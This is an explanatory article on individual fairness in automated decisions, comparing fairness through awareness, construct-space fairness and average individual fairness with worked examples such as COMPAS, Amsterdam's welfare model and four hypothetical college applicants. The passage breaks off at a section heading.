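# Individual fairness: fairness through awareness, construct and decision space, and average individual fairness compared

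## What problem is individual fairness meant to solve?

Individual fairness is the requirement that an institution treat similar people similarly when it decides about them by a fixed procedure, such as a computer program that ranks loan applicants or predicts who will commit another crime. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the requirement its first mathematical form, and several rival versions have followed. All of them grew out of dissatisfaction with group fairness, which compares averages across groups, such as the shares of women and men who get a loan. Group fairness remains the usual choice in practice. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that combine the two, finds that individual fairness is still underrepresented in deployed systems. It attributes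 the slow uptake to the difficulty of specifying who counts as similar to whom.

### Decision rules, scores and chance

A decision rule is a function that takes what an institution has recorded about a person and returns a decision, or a probability for each possible decision. Computer scientists also call it a classifier or a predictor.

The city of Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, and tried it on real applicants in 2023 before dropping it. The model used 15 data points on matters such as income, assets and housing, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. From these it computed a single risk score for each application. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that applications scoring above 0.56 went to staff for further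 investigation. The decision to investigate therefore depended on the cut-off as well as the score. Had the city moved the cut-off to 0.70, every applicant would have kept the same score, but fewer would have been investigated.

A rule can also leave the last step to chance. For years, Dutch medical schools directly admitted applicants with a school average of 8 or more out of 10 and held a lottery for many of the rest. *The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school* (de Visser, Fluit and colleagues, 2016) describes how the lottery sorted applicants into four bands by grade, from 7.5–7.9 down to 6.0–6.4, and weighted the draw 9:6:4:3 in favour of the higher bands. The schools lost this option from 2017, according to *The association between how medical students were selected and their perceived stress*. Two applicants with identical grades had identical chances, but one might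 become a doctor and the other not. Whether the lottery treated them alike depends on whether we compare their chances or their results. Dwork and colleagues compare chances, and when a college has one place left and two equally good candidates, it is hard to see what else equal treatment could mean.

A "positive" is a person to whom a rule gives the label it is meant to assign, such as "investigate", "high risk" or "admit". A false positive is a person who gets that label but should not have, like a welfare applicant who is investigated despite a faultless application. A false negative is a person who should have got the label but did not. Which error is harmful depends on the decision. A false positive in a jail decision loses their freedom, while a false positive in college admissions gains a place, and the person harmed is the qualified applicant whom the college turned away.

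### Fairness between groups

Statistical parity, the simplest group measure, requires that each group receive each decision at the same rate. The first version of the Amsterdam model failed this measure, flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones.

One may object that parity ignores whether the flags were right. Perhaps more applications in one group really did contain errors. The second common measure allows for this by looking only at people who did not deserve the label, and asking what share of them got it anyway:

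$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{false positives} + \text{true negatives}}$$

A true negative is someone the rule correctly did not flag. In Amsterdam, the false positive rate was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, so the model also failed this test.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field owes much of its creation to a dispute over the false positive rates of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* checked the scores against two years of later arrests. Of 1,795 black defendants who had not reoffended, 805 (45%) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants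 (23%). Defenders of the score could point out that, among defendants with a medium or high score, the share who reoffended was similar for black (63%) and white (59%) defendants, so the score meant about the same thing for both groups. Computer scientists then proved that, except in unusual cases, an imperfect score cannot equalise both rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Group measures thus conflict with one another. They remain popular because anyone can compute statistical parity from a list of decisions and group memberships, and error rates by adding the true outcomes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that this requires no assumptions about the population.

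### What an equal rate promises to one person

The same paper contains an example that shows how little these measures can guarantee. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, retell it as a story about jail. A society has two races, Blue and Green, and equal numbers of men and women in each. A court's decision rule sends every blue man and every green woman to jail, and lets every green man and every blue woman go. Put 100 people in each of the four categories, and let half of each category be harmless people who would never reoffend:

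| Group | People | In jail | Harmless people | Harmless people in jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue men | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Blue women | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Green men | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Green women | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **All blue** | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| **All green** | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| **All men** | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| **All women** | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

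The rule satisfies statistical parity exactly by race and by sex. The false positive rates also match, though this depends on the harmless people being spread evenly over the four categories. If 80 of the blue men and only 20 of the blue women were harmless, the false positive rate for blue people would be 80%, which an auditor would notice.

The trouble is that a rate is an average over people. Half of harmless blue people go to jail, as do half of harmless men, but a harmless blue man's risk is 100%. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi call the equal rates "cold comfort" to him.

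The obvious repair is to check blue men as a group of their own. Kearns, Neel and colleagues develop this idea. On a data set about crime in American communities, they trained rules with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups built from 18 protected attributes. But *d* yes-or-no attributes already give 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations to protect, and the paper proves that even checking a given rule against such a family can be computationally intractable in the worst case. No imperfect rule could give every conceivable subgroup this guarantee, because the people it misjudges are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%.

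Amsterdam ran into a milder form of the problem without any contrived categories. Its model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, so the city reweighted the training data and nearly closed that gap. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else had meanwhile grown. In the live pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The reweighting may not explain all of this, since the pilot also brought in new applicants. Still, narrowing the nationality gap did not protect parents from being wrongly flagged.

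Statistical parity also has the weakness that it constrains how many members of a group an institution selects, but not which ones. Dwork and colleagues call one way of exploiting this the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority apply to a firm, and half of each group are qualified. The firm hires the 50 qualified majority applicants and deliberately hires the 50 unqualified minority applicants. This satisfies statistical parity, since both groups have a hiring rate of 50%. When the minority recruits do badly, the firm can use their record to justify rejecting minority applicants in future.

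Dwork and colleagues concede that the scheme makes no business sense. They add a version without malice, in which the firm picks carefully from the majority and at random from the minority, and so builds the same bad record by accident. Something similar apparently happens with job interviews, where firms under audit invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best, though the only evidence for this is a private communication to Dwork and colleagues. Ignorance can produce the same result. If the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance, an employer who recruits finance people from both will meet its quotas but miss the first community's best people.

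Requiring equal false positive rates would expose the malicious firm, since it hired every unqualified minority applicant and no unqualified majority applicant. But that check needs a trustworthy record of who was qualified, and the firm may well be the one keeping it. The blue and green example also shows that equal false positive rates can hide just as much unfairness.

### Distance between people, and three definitions

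If guarantees about group averages are too weak, the natural alternative is to guarantee each person that like cases will be treated alike. This principle alone doesn't settle what is fair, because people can disagree about which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could claim to follow it, one by calling two defendants alike when they have the same score and the other by calling them alike when they are equally likely to reoffend.

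Turning the slogan into a test requires a distance between people, a number for each pair that is zero when the two should count as alike for the decision and grows as they differ in ways that matter to it. The distance depends on the task, so two people may be close as borrowers and far apart as heart patients. Institutions already use such measures. Dwork and colleagues cite credit scores in lending, and combinations of grades and test scores in college admissions.

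Once we have a measure of distance between people, we can check whether a rule treats similar people similarly. In the Dutch lottery, the distance can be the difference in school grades. Applicants with averages of 7.9 and 7.5 had the same chance of a place despite being 0.4 apart, but applicants with 7.5 and 7.4, only 0.1 apart, had chances in a ratio of 9 to 6. This odd result at the edge of a grade band is visible without comparing men with women, or Dutch with foreign applicants.

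*Fairness Through Awareness* requires that two people's chances of receiving any given decision differ by no more than the distance between the two people.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) define the distance between people by the qualities on which the decision should be based, even when nobody can measure those qualities directly. People who are close in these qualities must receive similar decisions. The paper calls the space of these qualities the construct space, and the space of recorded data about people the observed space.

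Average individual fairness, proposed by Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, requires nearly every person to have nearly the same error rate, averaged over many decisions about that person. Despite its name, this definition uses no measure of distance, or similarity, between people. It compares how often decisions about two people are wrong, however different those people are. Like group fairness, it uses error rates, but it averages over decisions instead of people, so the blue man has his own error rate.

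### Four applicants

One example illustrates all three definitions. Four people apply to a college. Each has a true level of preparedness for the course, from 0 to 1, and has taken a test meant to measure it.

| Applicant | True preparedness | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cleo | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The distance between two applicants is the absolute difference between their numbers. The college sees only the right-hand column. This does no harm for Ana, Cleo and Dev, because their test scores match their preparedness exactly. But Ben's test score is 0.18 below his preparedness, perhaps because he was ill on the day or had never seen a test of that kind.

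Ben's true preparedness differs from Ana's by 0.02 and from Cleo's by 0.28, so he and Ana are almost equally prepared. But his test score differs from Ana's by 0.20 and from Cleo's by only 0.10. A college that admits everyone who scores at least 0.70 accepts Ana and rejects Ben. Whether it has treated two similar people differently depends on whether we measure similarity by true preparedness or by test score.

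Neither column is enough to assess average individual fairness. A single decision about Ben is either right or wrong, so there is nothing to average. The four applicants' error rates could be compared only if each of them applied to many colleges.

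## What does fairness through awareness require of a decision rule?

Dwork and colleagues describe a decision rule as a function *M* that assigns to each person *x* a probability distribution *M*(*x*) over the possible outcomes. When the only outcomes are "admit" and "reject", this distribution comes down to one number, the person's chance of getting in. The similarity metric *d* gives the distance between two people for the task at hand, and a second measure, *D*, gives the distance between two probability distributions. A rule is fair if every pair of people *x* and *y* satisfies

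$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still treats it as the standard formulation of individual fairness.

The condition only limits how much two people's chances can differ. Two people at distance zero must have identical chances, but a college may also give identical chances to two people who are far apart. The condition also doesn't restrict which person gets the better chance. If a college admitted each applicant with a probability of one minus the test score, so that Dev had a 70% chance and Ana 20%, it would pass, because the differences in chances would still equal the differences in scores. Dwork and colleagues wanted this freedom so that one metric of creditworthiness could serve both an advertiser looking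 for people with good credit and another whose product is meant for people with bad credit.

### Two ways to compare chances

The simplest choice for *D* is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}|P(a)-Q(a)|$$

With two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference in chances. If Ana gets in with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.2. Total variation never exceeds 1, so if the metric places two people 1 or more apart, it doesn't limit how differently a rule may treat them. Whoever sets the metric must therefore scale it so that similar people are close to 0 apart and very different people close to 1. Differences between test scores that range from 0 to 1 already fit this scale.

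Total variation takes little notice of rare outcomes. If one welfare applicant has a 0.1% chance of a fraud investigation and another has a 1% chance, the distance is only 0.009, although the second applicant runs ten times the risk. The alternative in the paper, the relative ℓ∞ metric, compares ratios:

$$D_{\infty}(P,Q) = \max_{a}\, \log \max\left\{\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}, \frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}\right\}$$

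The two welfare applicants are now log 10, or about 2.3, apart. In this version, no outcome may be more than *e*<sup>*d*(*x*,*y*)</sup> times as likely for one person as for the other. The measure has no upper limit, so the metric does not have to keep all distances between 0 and 1. Distances far below 1 mean "similar", and distances far above 1 constrain the rule only weakly.

For the same distances between people, relative ℓ∞ is a stricter test than total variation. If Ben and Cleo are 0.1 apart, total variation allows them chances of 0.6 and 0.5, which differ by 0.1. Relative ℓ∞ does not, because it compares chances by the logarithm of their ratio, and the logarithm of 0.6/0.5 is about 0.18. It also requires that if Dev's chance is 0 or 1, everyone at a finite distance from Dev has the same chance.

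This version of the condition came from research on privacy. Cynthia Dwork is best known for inventing differential privacy, according to Quanta Magazine's interview with her, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016). Differential privacy adds randomness to every answer from a database so that nobody can tell from the answers whether a particular person's record is there. For two databases *x* and *y* that differ in *k* records, no answer may be more than *e*<sup>*εk*</sup> times as likely from one as from the other, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. If databases take the place of people and *d*(*x*, *y*) is *εk*, this is exactly the Lipschitz condition with relative ℓ∞, so differential privacy is a special case of the fairness definition. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) presents the same generalisation from the privacy side, replacing the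 count of differing records with any metric that suits the application.

The 2022 survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* cites the link as a reason to think that privacy and fairness can go together, but notes that researchers studying group fairness often find them in conflict. The link is only formal, however. A bank whose database gives differentially private answers has not guaranteed that it will treat two similar applicants similarly, because the distances in the privacy guarantee are between databases.

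### Finding the best fair rule

Fairness through awareness allows randomized decisions so that the chance of a yes can change gradually from one person to the next. A rule that answers only yes or no needs a cutoff, and two people on either side of it have chances of 1 and 0, however similar they are.

A rule that gives everyone the same chances satisfies the condition under any metric, because the left-hand side is then zero for every pair. For example, a college could admit everybody, admit nobody, or flip a coin for each applicant. This is an easy way to be fair but rarely a useful one. Still, it means that a decision-maker can always find some fair rule and can then look for the best one.

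To define "best", Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker state a loss *L*(*x*, *a*), the cost of giving person *x* outcome *a*. The task is to find the rule with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the condition:

$$\min_{M}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\sum_{a\in A} M(x)(a)\,L(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)\ \text{ for all } x,y\in V$$

Here *V* is the set of people, *A* the set of outcomes, and *M*(*x*)(*a*) the probability that *x* receives *a*. For both choices of *D*, the loss and the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so the optimization problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

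The distance between any two of the four applicants is the difference in their test scores. The college wants to admit Ana and Ben and reject Cleo and Dev, and it counts a loss of 1 for each wrong decision. The table gives each applicant's chance of admission under three rules.

| Applicant | Test score | College wants | Cut-off at 0.55 | Coin flip | Chance equal to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
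| Ana | 0.80 | in | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.60 | in | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cleo | 0.50 | out | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dev | 0.30 | out | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **Average loss** | | | **0** | **0.50** | **0.35** |

The cut-off gives the college everything it wants but breaks the condition. Ben and Cleo are the worst case, since their chances differ by 1 and their scores by only 0.1. The coin flip is fair and useless. Admitting each applicant with a probability equal to the test score is also fair, and no fair rule has a lower loss under total variation. To see why, write *p* for each applicant's chance of admission. The average loss is

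$$\frac{2-(p_{\text{Ana}}-p_{\text{Dev}})-(p_{\text{Ben}}-p_{\text{Cleo}})}{4}$$

The condition caps the first difference at 0.5 and the second at 0.1, so the loss cannot fall below (2 − 0.6)/4 = 0.35. Some other rules also achieve this loss. For example, if the college lowers all four chances by 0.05, the expected number of admissions falls from 2.2 to 2, which might suit a college with two places. With relative ℓ∞ and the same distances, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.43, not much better than the 0.5 from flipping a coin.

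A loss of 0.35 is high for a college that knows exactly whom it wants. The college must reject Ben four times in ten and admit Cleo half the time, because its loss function favors admitting Ben and rejecting Cleo while the metric treats them as very similar. If the college is right about them, test scores are a poor measure of how similar applicants are.

The college still has to turn these chances into decisions. If it draws lots separately for each applicant, Ben and Cleo get different results half the time, and one time in five Cleo gets in and Ben does not. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) points out that people may also find it unfair that the same person could apply twice and get different answers. The paper studies a simple remedy, in which the college draws a single random cut-off between 0 and 1 and admits everyone whose probability reaches it. Ana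 still gets in 80% of the time. But Ben and Cleo now get different results only when the cut-off lands between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time, and Cleo never gets in without Ben.

Wu and colleagues prove that no other way of drawing preserves fairness better. The drawback is that the number admitted varies widely between draws. In 20% of draws the cut-off lands above 0.8 and the college admits nobody, while in 30% it admits all four. Once the college has drawn its cut-off, it applies an ordinary yes/no rule, so the guarantee holds only on average over the draws.

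Each pair of people adds a constraint, so four applicants produce six pairs, but 10,000 produce almost 50 million. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a faster method from differential privacy. It represents each person by a randomly chosen stand-in. The probability of choosing a particular stand-in falls exponentially with distance, so the stand-in is usually someone close by. The loss is the average distance between people and their stand-ins. It stays bounded if people are not packed too closely and the population's "doubling dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which people can differ, is small. The paper also proves that for some populations, the loss of every rule that satisfies the relative ℓ∞ condition grows at least in proportion to this dimension. Fairness can therefore reduce accuracy more when people differ in many ways at once.

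### When fair treatment of individuals leaves groups unequal

Suppose Ana and Cleo went to North school, and Ben and Dev went to South school. If the rule sets each applicant's chance equal to their test score, the average chance is 0.65 for North's applicants and 0.45 for South's. The rule therefore fails statistical parity by 0.20, even though it treats similar individuals similarly.

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large this gap can get. Picture each group as a heap of earth spread over the places where its members sit in the metric. The earthmover distance between the groups, also known as the Wasserstein distance, is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

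$$d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)=\min_{h}\sum_{x,y}h(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

Here *h*(*x*, *y*) is the share of group *S*'s heap that moves from *x* to *y*. The shares leaving each *x* must add up to what *S*'s heap holds there, and the shares arriving at each *y* must add up to what *T*'s heap holds there. For the two schools, the plan with the shortest average distance moves Ben's half of the heap to Ana and Dev's half to Cleo. Each half travels 0.2, so the earthmover distance is 0.2.

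"Fairness Through Awareness" proves that the largest parity gap a rule can have while satisfying the condition equals the earthmover distance between the two groups. This holds for total variation when no two people are more than 1 apart and the metric obeys the triangle inequality (going from one person to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly). The gap can be no larger because the transport plan pairs up members of the two groups, and the chances within each pair differ by no more than the pair's distance, so the group averages differ by no more than the average distance within pairs. Linear programming duality shows that some fair rule produces a gap this large. For relative ℓ∞, the paper proves only that the gap cannot exceed the earthmover distance.

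The Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees near-parity between two groups exactly when the earthmover distance between them is small. This guarantee is based on the worst rule that satisfies the condition, so a particular rule may come closer to parity. If Ana and Dev had gone to one school and Ben and Cleo to the other, the earthmover distance would still be 0.2, but a rule that set each person's chance equal to their test score would give both schools an average chance of 0.55.

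Groups that are far apart create a more serious difficulty, which the paper illustrates with loan advertisements. Take 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Under a metric based on something like credit scores, they form two tight clusters that are far apart. The low-credit cluster holds 90 minority and 90 majority members, and the high-credit cluster holds the other 10 minority and 810 majority members. A bank that advertises its better loan only to the high-credit cluster satisfies the condition, even though 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority see the better offer. A hostile bank could show the low-credit cluster an insulting advertisement instead, driving away most of its minority customers and few of the others, and still satisfy the condition.

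Adding statistical parity as a further requirement does not help. To give the minority the same chance of seeing the better loan, the bank must treat low-credit minority members much like the high-credit cluster. It must then do the same for majority members with similarly low credit, so it ends up treating everybody alike and can no longer use credit scores.

The repair that Dwork and colleagues call fair affirmative action requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but not between groups. It first matches each member of one group to a lottery over members of the other. The lotteries together must cover the second group evenly, similar people must have similar lotteries, and the total distance between people and their matches must be as small as possible. For the two schools, this matches Ben to Ana with probability 0.65 and to Cleo with probability 0.35, and Dev's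 probabilities are reversed. The college then solves the linear program for Ana and Cleo alone, with a loss that also counts the results for the people matched to them. Ben and Dev each receive an average of Ana's and Cleo's chances, weighted by their match probabilities, so Ben's chance is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.695.

| Applicant | School | Test score | Chance before repair | Chance after repair |
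|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Cleo | North | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Ben | South | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.695 |
| Dev | South | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.605 |

Both schools now have an average chance of 0.65. Ben and Cleo are the only pair that breaks the condition, since their chances differ by 0.195 and the most allowed is 0.1. The college's average loss rises from 0.35 to about 0.40. Cleo has the most reason to complain, since Dev scored 0.2 lower but now has a better chance.

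If the college had reached parity by ignoring all distances between the schools, it could have raised South's average by choosing the wrong people from South, which is the self-fulfilling prophecy again. Matching over the shortest distance tends to pair strong applicants with strong ones. A related approach changes the metric itself, on the view that test scores don't measure potential that people had no chance to develop. The best student at South then counts as close to the best student at North, whatever their scores. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Dwork compares fair affirmative action to the Texas policy of guaranteeing the top students of every high school a place at a state university.

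Pushing for parity between groups can reduce individual fairness, by an amount that depends on how the groups differ. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment on a real data set, Adult, with a tool that adjusts data to bring groups closer to parity. Individual fairness was more likely to fall when the groups had different averages than when they differed only in spread, even at the same earthmover distance. In the studies of hiring and bail in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people preferred algorithms that gave similar individuals the same chance over both affirmative and discriminatory algorithms.

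### Who sets the distances, and what they can prevent

All of this takes the metric as given. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, rather than the decision-maker choosing it, and that it would be public and open to continual revision. Ideally it would express the truth about who is similar to whom, and otherwise society's best approximation. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Dwork calls this openness "sunshine", but doubts that people can agree on who is similar to whom and expects any first attempt to be wrong. George, in *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, reports that she later added that the metric would have to come from a fair system, which does not always exist. Obtaining such a metric in practice remains an open problem, according to *Operationalizing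 Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026).

This division of labour stems from distrust of the decision-maker. The paper's main example comes from a 2010 article in *The Wall Street Journal* about a tracking company that sorted website visitors into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", consisted of people aged 25 to 44 with children and a median household income just over $50,000. The credit card company Capital One used the groups to decide which cards to show visitors. In the paper's scheme, the tracking company holds the data and must sort people by a rule that satisfies the condition, while the card company may only state its preferences through the loss function. If the card company then uses only the group labels, it cannot widen the differences between people, because further processing of the outcomes never increases either measure of *D*.

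Dwork and colleagues list the abuses they want to prevent. The crudest is openly testing for membership of a group and giving its members worse outcomes. A subtler one is testing for membership indirectly, through other data. Deleting race or sex from the records does not prevent this, since months of online activity may reveal both. The best-known case is redlining, in which lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white. A broader form of redlining is cutting off any segment of customers in which the group is over-represented. The list also includes the self-fulfilling prophecy and "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one excellent majority applicant so that it can cite that person when minority applicants complain.

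How far the condition prevents these practices depends on the metric. If two people with equal ability to repay a loan are at distance zero wherever they live, a bank cannot treat them differently because of their postcodes. It also cannot reject one excellent applicant while accepting others just like that person. But if the metric counts a difference in postcode as relevant, redlining satisfies the condition. And even when the metric reflects credit accurately, the hostile loan advertisement still excludes a disproportionately minority group.

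The metric may also need to take group membership into account, which is the "awareness" in the paper's title. If the best students go into engineering in one community and finance in the other, a metric that ignores membership places those students far apart. A metric that accounts for this difference places them close together, and the condition then protects the engineers.

### People who want different things

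The Lipschitz condition compares what people receive, regardless of whether they wanted it. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) uses a university careers fair to show how this can hurt the people the condition should protect. Three equally qualified computer science students each get one interview, with employer X, Y or Z, and each prefers a different employer. Because the students are at distance zero, the condition requires all three to have the same chance of getting each interview, which rules out giving every student their favourite.

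Envy-freeness, an older standard from economics for dividing things among people with different tastes, requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. Giving the three students their favourites meets this standard. But if a fourth student with much worse grades also wants X and gets no interview, he envies the student who got X. The arrangement is then not envy-free, though few people would call it discrimination.

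Kim and colleagues combine the two ideas. In preference-informed individual fairness, a person may receive something very different from what a similar person receives, as long as they like it at least as much as something the Lipschitz condition would have allowed. Formally, for every two people *i* and *j* there must be an alternative distribution *p* such that

$$D(p, M(j)) \le d(i,j) \quad\text{and}\quad i \text{ likes } M(i) \text{ at least as much as } p$$

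At the fair, the student who gets an interview with X has no complaint when compared with the student who gets Y, because an interview with Y would have satisfied the condition and she prefers X. The fourth student has no claim either, because his grades are far from theirs. Any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition passes this test (with *p* as *i*'s own distribution), and so does any envy-free rule (with *p* as *j*'s).

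If each person cares only about getting their favourite outcome, and favourites are spread evenly over *k* outcomes, a rule that must treat everyone alike satisfies one person in *k* on average, while the relaxed definition allows a rule that satisfies everyone. For two common ways of modelling preferences, the new constraints remain linear, so the best rule can still be found with manageable computation. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021) has since applied the definition to matching doctors with hospitals.

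However, the relaxed definition allows a decision-maker to give people what they prefer without requiring it. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three outcomes, where everyone values only the first. The decision-maker would most like to give the second outcome to half the people and the third to the other half. The Lipschitz condition forbids this split, and the decision-maker's best uniform choice happens to be the first outcome. The relaxed definition permits the split because both outcomes are worthless to everyone, so nobody envies anyone else. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a minimum level of welfare where this is a concern. They also acknowledge that some legal ideas of equal treatment may require going against people's preferences.

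The relaxed definition also assumes that the decision-maker knows what people want. In one of the paper's examples, a website can show an advertisement for either a well-paid technology job or children's toys. Under the original condition, applied to each advertisement separately, a qualified parent must see the job as often as a qualified person without children, even if the parent would rather see toys. The relaxed definition lifts this requirement. But websites usually guess preferences from behaviour, and Kim and colleagues warn that the guesses may be less accurate for minorities. If the site wrongly concludes that a mother would rather see toys, it can show her fewer job advertisements and still appear to satisfy the relaxed definition.

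## What changes when similarity is defined in construct space?

If the college admits each applicant with a probability equal to their test score, it satisfies the Lipschitz condition on scores. But Ana's and Ben's chances then differ by 0.20, while their true preparedness differs by only 0.02. If the metric is the difference in preparedness, the gap in their chances is ten times what the condition allows.

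Friedler and colleagues side with preparedness, and then ask what a college can guarantee when it has only the test scores.

### Three spaces

The framework adds a decision space to the construct space of true qualities and the observed space of records. The decision space contains the possible decisions, which may be yes-or-no answers, probabilities, or predictions such as an expected grade. Each space has a distance between its members, and the distances in construct space are assumed to be correct for the task.

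Their running example is a college that wants to admit people with potential and believes that grit contributes to it. Grit is roughly the ability to pursue a chosen goal with passion and perseverance. It can't be observed directly, so researchers compute a score from people's descriptions of themselves in a survey. The applicant's grit belongs to construct space and the survey score to observed space. An applicant who guesses what the college is looking for might score well without having much grit.

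Other stand-ins on their list are IQ for intelligence, years of experience for knowledge of a job, and a family history of crime for a prisoner's propensity to commit crime. Family history can be a poor measure of that propensity, since two prisoners with the same propensity end up far apart in observed space if only one of them has a brother in jail.

Fairness, in this framework, is a property of the whole path from the real person to the decision. Write *f* for that path, *d*<sub>P</sub> for the distance in construct space and *d*<sub>O</sub> for the distance between decisions. The process is (ε, ε′)-fair if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

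$$d_P(x,y)\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_O(f(x),f(y))\le\varepsilon'$$

A college might choose ε = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.10. Any two applicants whose preparedness differs by at most 0.05 must then have chances that differ by at most 0.10. The definition does not constrain other pairs. Only Ana and Ben are that close, and their chances differ by 0.20, so the college does not meet the definition.

### How measurement error reaches the decision

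The college went wrong because the test misplaced Ben relative to the others. Friedler and colleagues measure this kind of error by distortion, the largest change in the distance between any two people on the way from one space to another. If *g* turns each person into a record and *d̂* is the distance between records, the distortion of *g* is

$$\rho_g=\max_{x,y}\left|\,d_P(x,y)-\hat d(g(x),g(y))\,\right|$$

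| Pair | Distance in preparedness | Distance in test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ana and Dev | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Ben and Dev | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Cleo and Dev | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The test has a distortion of 0.18, and Ben accounts for all of it. Because distortion is a worst case over all pairs, it would still be at least 0.18 even if the test had measured another 10,000 applicants perfectly.

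The WYSIWYG assumption ("what you see is what you get") is that the distortion between construct space and observed space is very small, such as 0.01. A college makes this assumption when it treats some combination of SAT scores and school grades as a correct comparison of applicants' ability. The formal statement requires only that some mapping with low distortion exist, which may not be the one actually used. For the four applicants, a test that gave Ben the same score as Ana would have a distortion of just 0.02, but they didn't take that test. The assumption is useful only if it refers to the actual measurements, which is how the proof below uses it.

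A decision rule can add distortion of its own. In this framework, an individual fairness mechanism is a rule that keeps the distances between decisions within some small δ′ of the distances between records, so it may not treat similar people very differently or very different people alike. Flipping a coin for everyone therefore does not qualify, although it satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

Theorem 4.1 combines the two errors. Suppose the measurements have a distortion of at most δ and the rule a distortion of at most δ′. Take two people who are at most ε apart in construct space. Measurement changes their distance by at most δ, so their records are at most ε + δ apart. The rule changes the distance by at most another δ′, so

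$$d_O(f(x),f(y))\le\varepsilon+\delta+\delta'$$

The process is therefore (ε, ε′)-fair with ε′ = ε + δ + δ′, but another of the paper's theorems shows that no such guarantee is possible when decisions are yes/no.

Admitting people with a probability equal to their score leaves all distances unchanged, so δ′ is 0. Ana and Ben are 0.02 apart in preparedness, and the test can add as much as 0.18 to that distance. By the theorem, their chances of admission can differ by at most 0.20. They differ by exactly that much, so no smaller bound would hold in general. The guarantee is weak because, with this test, the college can promise two equally prepared applicants only that their chances will be within 0.18 of each other.

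A college willing to decide largely by lot can guarantee fairness without the WYSIWYG assumption, although Friedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can. It could admit each applicant with a probability of 0.45 plus a tenth of the score, which gives chances of 0.53, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.48. Every pair then satisfies even the Lipschitz condition on true preparedness. But the rule's average loss, counted as before, is 0.485, which is hardly better than the 0.50 for a coin flip and much worse than the 0.35 for chances equal to scores. A college that could see preparedness and used it as the probability would have an average loss of only 0.305. Fairness is therefore possible with poor measurement, but only with a much higher average loss. The college also needs to know roughly how poor the test is to decide how far to shrink the differences between applicants' chances.

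### When the errors follow group lines

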